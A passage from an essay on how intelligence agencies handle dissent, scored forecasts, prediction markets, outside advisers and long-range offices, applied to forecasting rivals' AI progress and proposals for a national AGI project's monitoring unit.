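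American inspectors found after the invasion that the bureau was right. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets. But the dissent had little effect on policy. The public version of the estimate, released the same month, mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that a whole agency doubted the programme existed. The dissent appeared in full in the classified text, which few members of Congress are known to have read.

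The specialists' doubts also had little effect on the broader judgments. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but still joined the majority in judging that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau accepted the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A dissent procedure can only preserve disagreements that already exist, so it doesn't help when every agency shares the same assumption.

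After the Iraq intelligence failure, a 2004 act set standards for analysis and created an ombudsman to protect it from political pressure. A later directive required agencies to use a common set of words for probability. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) credits this requirement with modest improvements, but warns that the ombudsman answers to the same leaders who would apply the pressure. Curlee and Feinberg are strong critics of the administration, but their point about the chain of command applies under any president.

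American agencies have stronger models for handling dissent. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement from procedures that resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Its members ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous. If the intelligence agencies had sent the question of Iraq's aluminum tubes to a panel like this, centrifuge specialists could have decided it. The method suits technical questions best, because a panel has a harder time settling what a foreign leader intends.

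### Markets and scored forecasts

A minister can learn from a dissent that someone disagrees, but dissents rarely include odds. Prediction markets were meant to supply them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a public market on events in the Middle East, but cancelled it in July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. The US intelligence agencies opened a classified market in 2010. Its forecasts compared well with those in official reports, though researchers dispute how much of the difference came from the method. The market closed around 2020, and the agencies have announced no classified successor.

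Markets need many traders, and a classified network limits who can join. When buyers and sellers are scarce, a market can use a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. In one common design, a trader who spends m points on "yes" moves the price from p to:

new price = 1 − (1 − p)e^(−m/b)

Here b is a setting that fixes how hard the price is to move. Suppose the price is 50 percent and each trader has 100 points to spend. With b at 100, one confident trader can push the price to 82 percent. With b at 1,000, the same trader can move it only to 55 percent, and it takes ten such traders to reach 82. If only three people on the network know about the subject, they can push the price no higher than 63 percent at that setting. The organisers therefore have to choose between a price that one overconfident person can distort and one that barely moves when the few knowledgeable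 people trade.

A market open to everyone on a network also can't safely include evidence from a restricted compartment, because thousands of people would see a sudden jump in the price and infer that someone knew something. Analysts who obey the rules therefore have to leave out their best evidence. They can trade only at a secure terminal, usually when they have other work to do.

Britain avoided most of these problems by leaving out classified information. In April 2020 the government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site for officials that runs on an unclassified system. Forecasters give probabilities using only public information, and the site scores their accuracy. A year later, The Economist reported that about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, although only about 200 took part regularly. A site like this can work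 with modest participation because it has far more potential participants than a classified one and doesn't need constant trading, as a market does.

Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting site, lets a junior official's forecast count as much as a general's, and its scores can show whose forecasts deserve more weight. But ministers can ignore the results, and the government has not published scores that would let outsiders compare the site with its formal assessments. The format also suits questions that can be scored within months. "Will a Chinese company release a model that passes this test by June?" is easy to score, but "Is China close to a decisive lead in AI?" isn't.

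American agencies have done less to score their ordinary estimates. Their standard vocabulary defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, so a reviewer can now assign a rough score to a sentence that uses the word. If the event happens, the Brier score could be from 0.04 to 0.20, depending on which probability in that range the analyst had in mind. Analysts could remove that ambiguity by putting a number next to the word.

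### Outsiders with access

Outsiders with access can correct an estimate directly, as President Kennedy's science adviser showed when his panel dismissed the CIA's warnings about Soviet cybernetics. In late 2024 the National Intelligence Council set up the External Research Council to provide outside advice, but Gabbard abolished it the following August. In its fact sheet on the reorganisation, ODNI called the members politically appointed partisans who had brought their biases into the intelligence process, but it gave no examples of judgments they had changed. The accusation could be true, since officials can pick outsiders for their opinions, as they did with Team B. The Senate committee's remedy for that problem in 1978 was a broader mix of members. The same change to the External Research Council would have addressed ODNI's charge without ending outside advice.

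For AI, outsiders also need access to the companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to report the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required particular tests or reports of particular capabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's testing institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. These arrangements give government scientists access to systems the public has not seen, which secret intelligence collection abroad would not do.

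Officials can still receive stale information. In 2025 OpenAI's own policy called for new tests after a doubling of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with more efficient methods. Anthropic's policy called for them after a fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold rise. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI would test every 3.6 months, Anthropic every 7.2 and Google DeepMind every 9.3. An official looking at the latest results from all three could therefore be comparing systems at quite different stages of development. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at fixed intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and whenever a listed capability appears.

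Testing shows officials what a model can do now, but a forecast must also predict what comes later. If only cleared officials see the test results, people outside government can't use them to correct their forecasts.

Public forecasting programmes for policymakers rely on open forecasts from people without inside access. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started one in 2020, inviting anyone to answer questions about technology and security. The programme later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and then to RAND. Anyone can score the record of such programmes, and the forecasters work outside the officials' chain of command. But they all lack information that companies hold back, as did the public forecasters who misjudged the mathematics olympiad.

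### The offices that looked furthest ahead

Long-range forecasting needs some protection from daily business, and the United States once had two offices for it. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American military prospects with those of rivals over decades. In 1978 the Senate committee asked for such comparisons, because intelligence estimates are not designed to make them. Andrew Marshall, who had briefed Team B, ran the office until January 2015.

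On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus. Critics saw a political motive. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed to a Pentagon social media post accusing the office of a part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the office, defended it on the website of CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. He wrote that about a dozen staff with a research budget of roughly $20 million had foreseen China's military challenge decades early.

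The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. Its standing in 2026 is unclear, because the Pentagon's register of senior posts, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), still lists the office and its director's post as disestablished and names no successor. Both accounts could be right if the restored office no longer has a director senior enough to be listed.

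The office was itself extremely closed, which made it an odd remedy for closed forecasting. Many of its products were highly classified and some went to only one or two readers, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Its direct line to the defence secretary avoided the layers of hierarchy that can alter a judgment on its way up, but it also meant that few people could find mistakes, and that nobody outside can check whether the forecast about China was typical of the office's work.

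*Global Trends* was much more open. The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group published it every four or five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Gabbard closed the group in August 2025 and stopped the edition already in draft. ODNI said in a fact sheet that the draft broke professional standards and served political aims that conflicted with the president's national security goals. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

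Outsiders cannot judge whether the analysts slanted the draft without seeing it. If they did, the fact sheet should have identified the slanted judgments. Conflict with a president's priorities is a poor reason to reject a forecast, because those priorities are not evidence about the world in 2045.

Critics have overstated what the series achieved. In QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former senior officer of the Council, praises earlier editions for identifying a global pandemic and more international migration as possibilities. A report that lists many possibilities over twenty years will include some that happen, and there is no penalty for the rest. The series was more valuable as a public document that anyone could read and dispute.

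The closures were part of wider cuts at ODNI. It had nearly 2,000 staff when Gabbard took office in February 2025 and planned to have about 1,300 after the August reorganization, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Officials describe this as cutting waste and duplication. In June 2026 her acting successor fired six more people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source said they had no tasks or outdated ones, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). Gabbard also told IARPA, the research agency behind the forecasting contest, to favor solutions to near-term problems over long-term concepts. Ten-year AI forecasts would be hard to justify under that instruction.

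### A unit to watch rivals inside an AGI project

Some people in Washington want the government to build AGI in a single national project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether that is wise, proposes that such a project have a division to track rivals' progress, mainly China's, and suggests the Office of Net Assessment as one model. The division would follow data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling and the work of leading Chinese researchers, and much of its evidence would be public. She wants it strictly separate from the teams building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate rivals' progress to justify going faster.

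The Manhattan Project had its own unit for assessing foreign atomic work, under General Groves. In November 1944 its Alsos mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The unit reached the right answer from inside the project largely because its scientists could read captured documents and question German physicists. But the finding didn't slow the work, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of it. By then the project's leaders had other reasons to finish. Groves later misjudged the Soviet programme, where he had no captured papers to check his estimates against.

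Separation would remove one motive for exaggeration and leave several others. The division's own budget and importance would grow with the threat. It would report to leaders who had staked their careers on the race, and a six-month difference in a rival's progress could decide whether they skipped a safety test. It would also be small and highly classified, so few outsiders could challenge it. Too much distance from the builders would weaken its forecasts, because the builders would be best able to tell whether a rival's new method was a breakthrough or a dead end.

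The plan also joins two jobs that intelligence agencies try to keep apart. One division would both judge how close China was and draft detailed plans for crises, such as a threat of war or the theft of a model. Analysts who had spent a year planning for a Chinese breakthrough might be too quick to see signs of one. Elsewhere in her paper, Hastings-Woodhouse separates the team that estimates the project's risks from the people who manage them, for much the same reason. She has that team state probabilities at every checkpoint but does not ask the division that watches rivals for any, although it needs them at least as much.

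Her safeguards mainly protect against exaggeration, and she argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's AI. Eric Schmidt made the opposite mistake in his 2024 estimate of the American lead. To avoid both errors, a division would need its analysts to record their own odds before a superior saw them, and an outside group to answer the same questions from public evidence. By comparing the two sets of answers, leaders could at least see where secret evidence, or pressure from superiors, was making a difference.

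### What openness costs

Every outsider who sees secret evidence might leak it. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 10 percent with 20 outsiders and 63 percent with 200. The gain in accuracy from adding outsiders levels off much sooner. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, going from 20 outsiders to 200 lowers the error variance of their average forecast by only 15 percent. An agency that must protect a fragile source therefore does best with a small group of outsiders who think differently from its staff and from each other.

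Leaks also damage the estimating process. After one-sided stories about Team B appeared, Senator Hart wanted estimates to stay highly classified so that analysts could report unwelcome facts without fear of political consequences. But he also wanted the director to allow an orderly public debate, because selective leaks were already giving people a distorted one.

Publishing can help adversaries too. If an agency reveals that it measures a rival's AI programme by how much power its data centres use, the rival can build its own generators or spread the work over more sites. Criminals who read that a model is good at finding software flaws learn which model to steal, and developers can train their systems on published test questions until the scores mean little. Agencies can reduce these risks by releasing the forecast without the source, or the method without the questions. Cosmic Bazaar's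 forecasters don't use secrets, so it puts none at risk, but a foreign spy who saw its questions would still learn what worried the British government.
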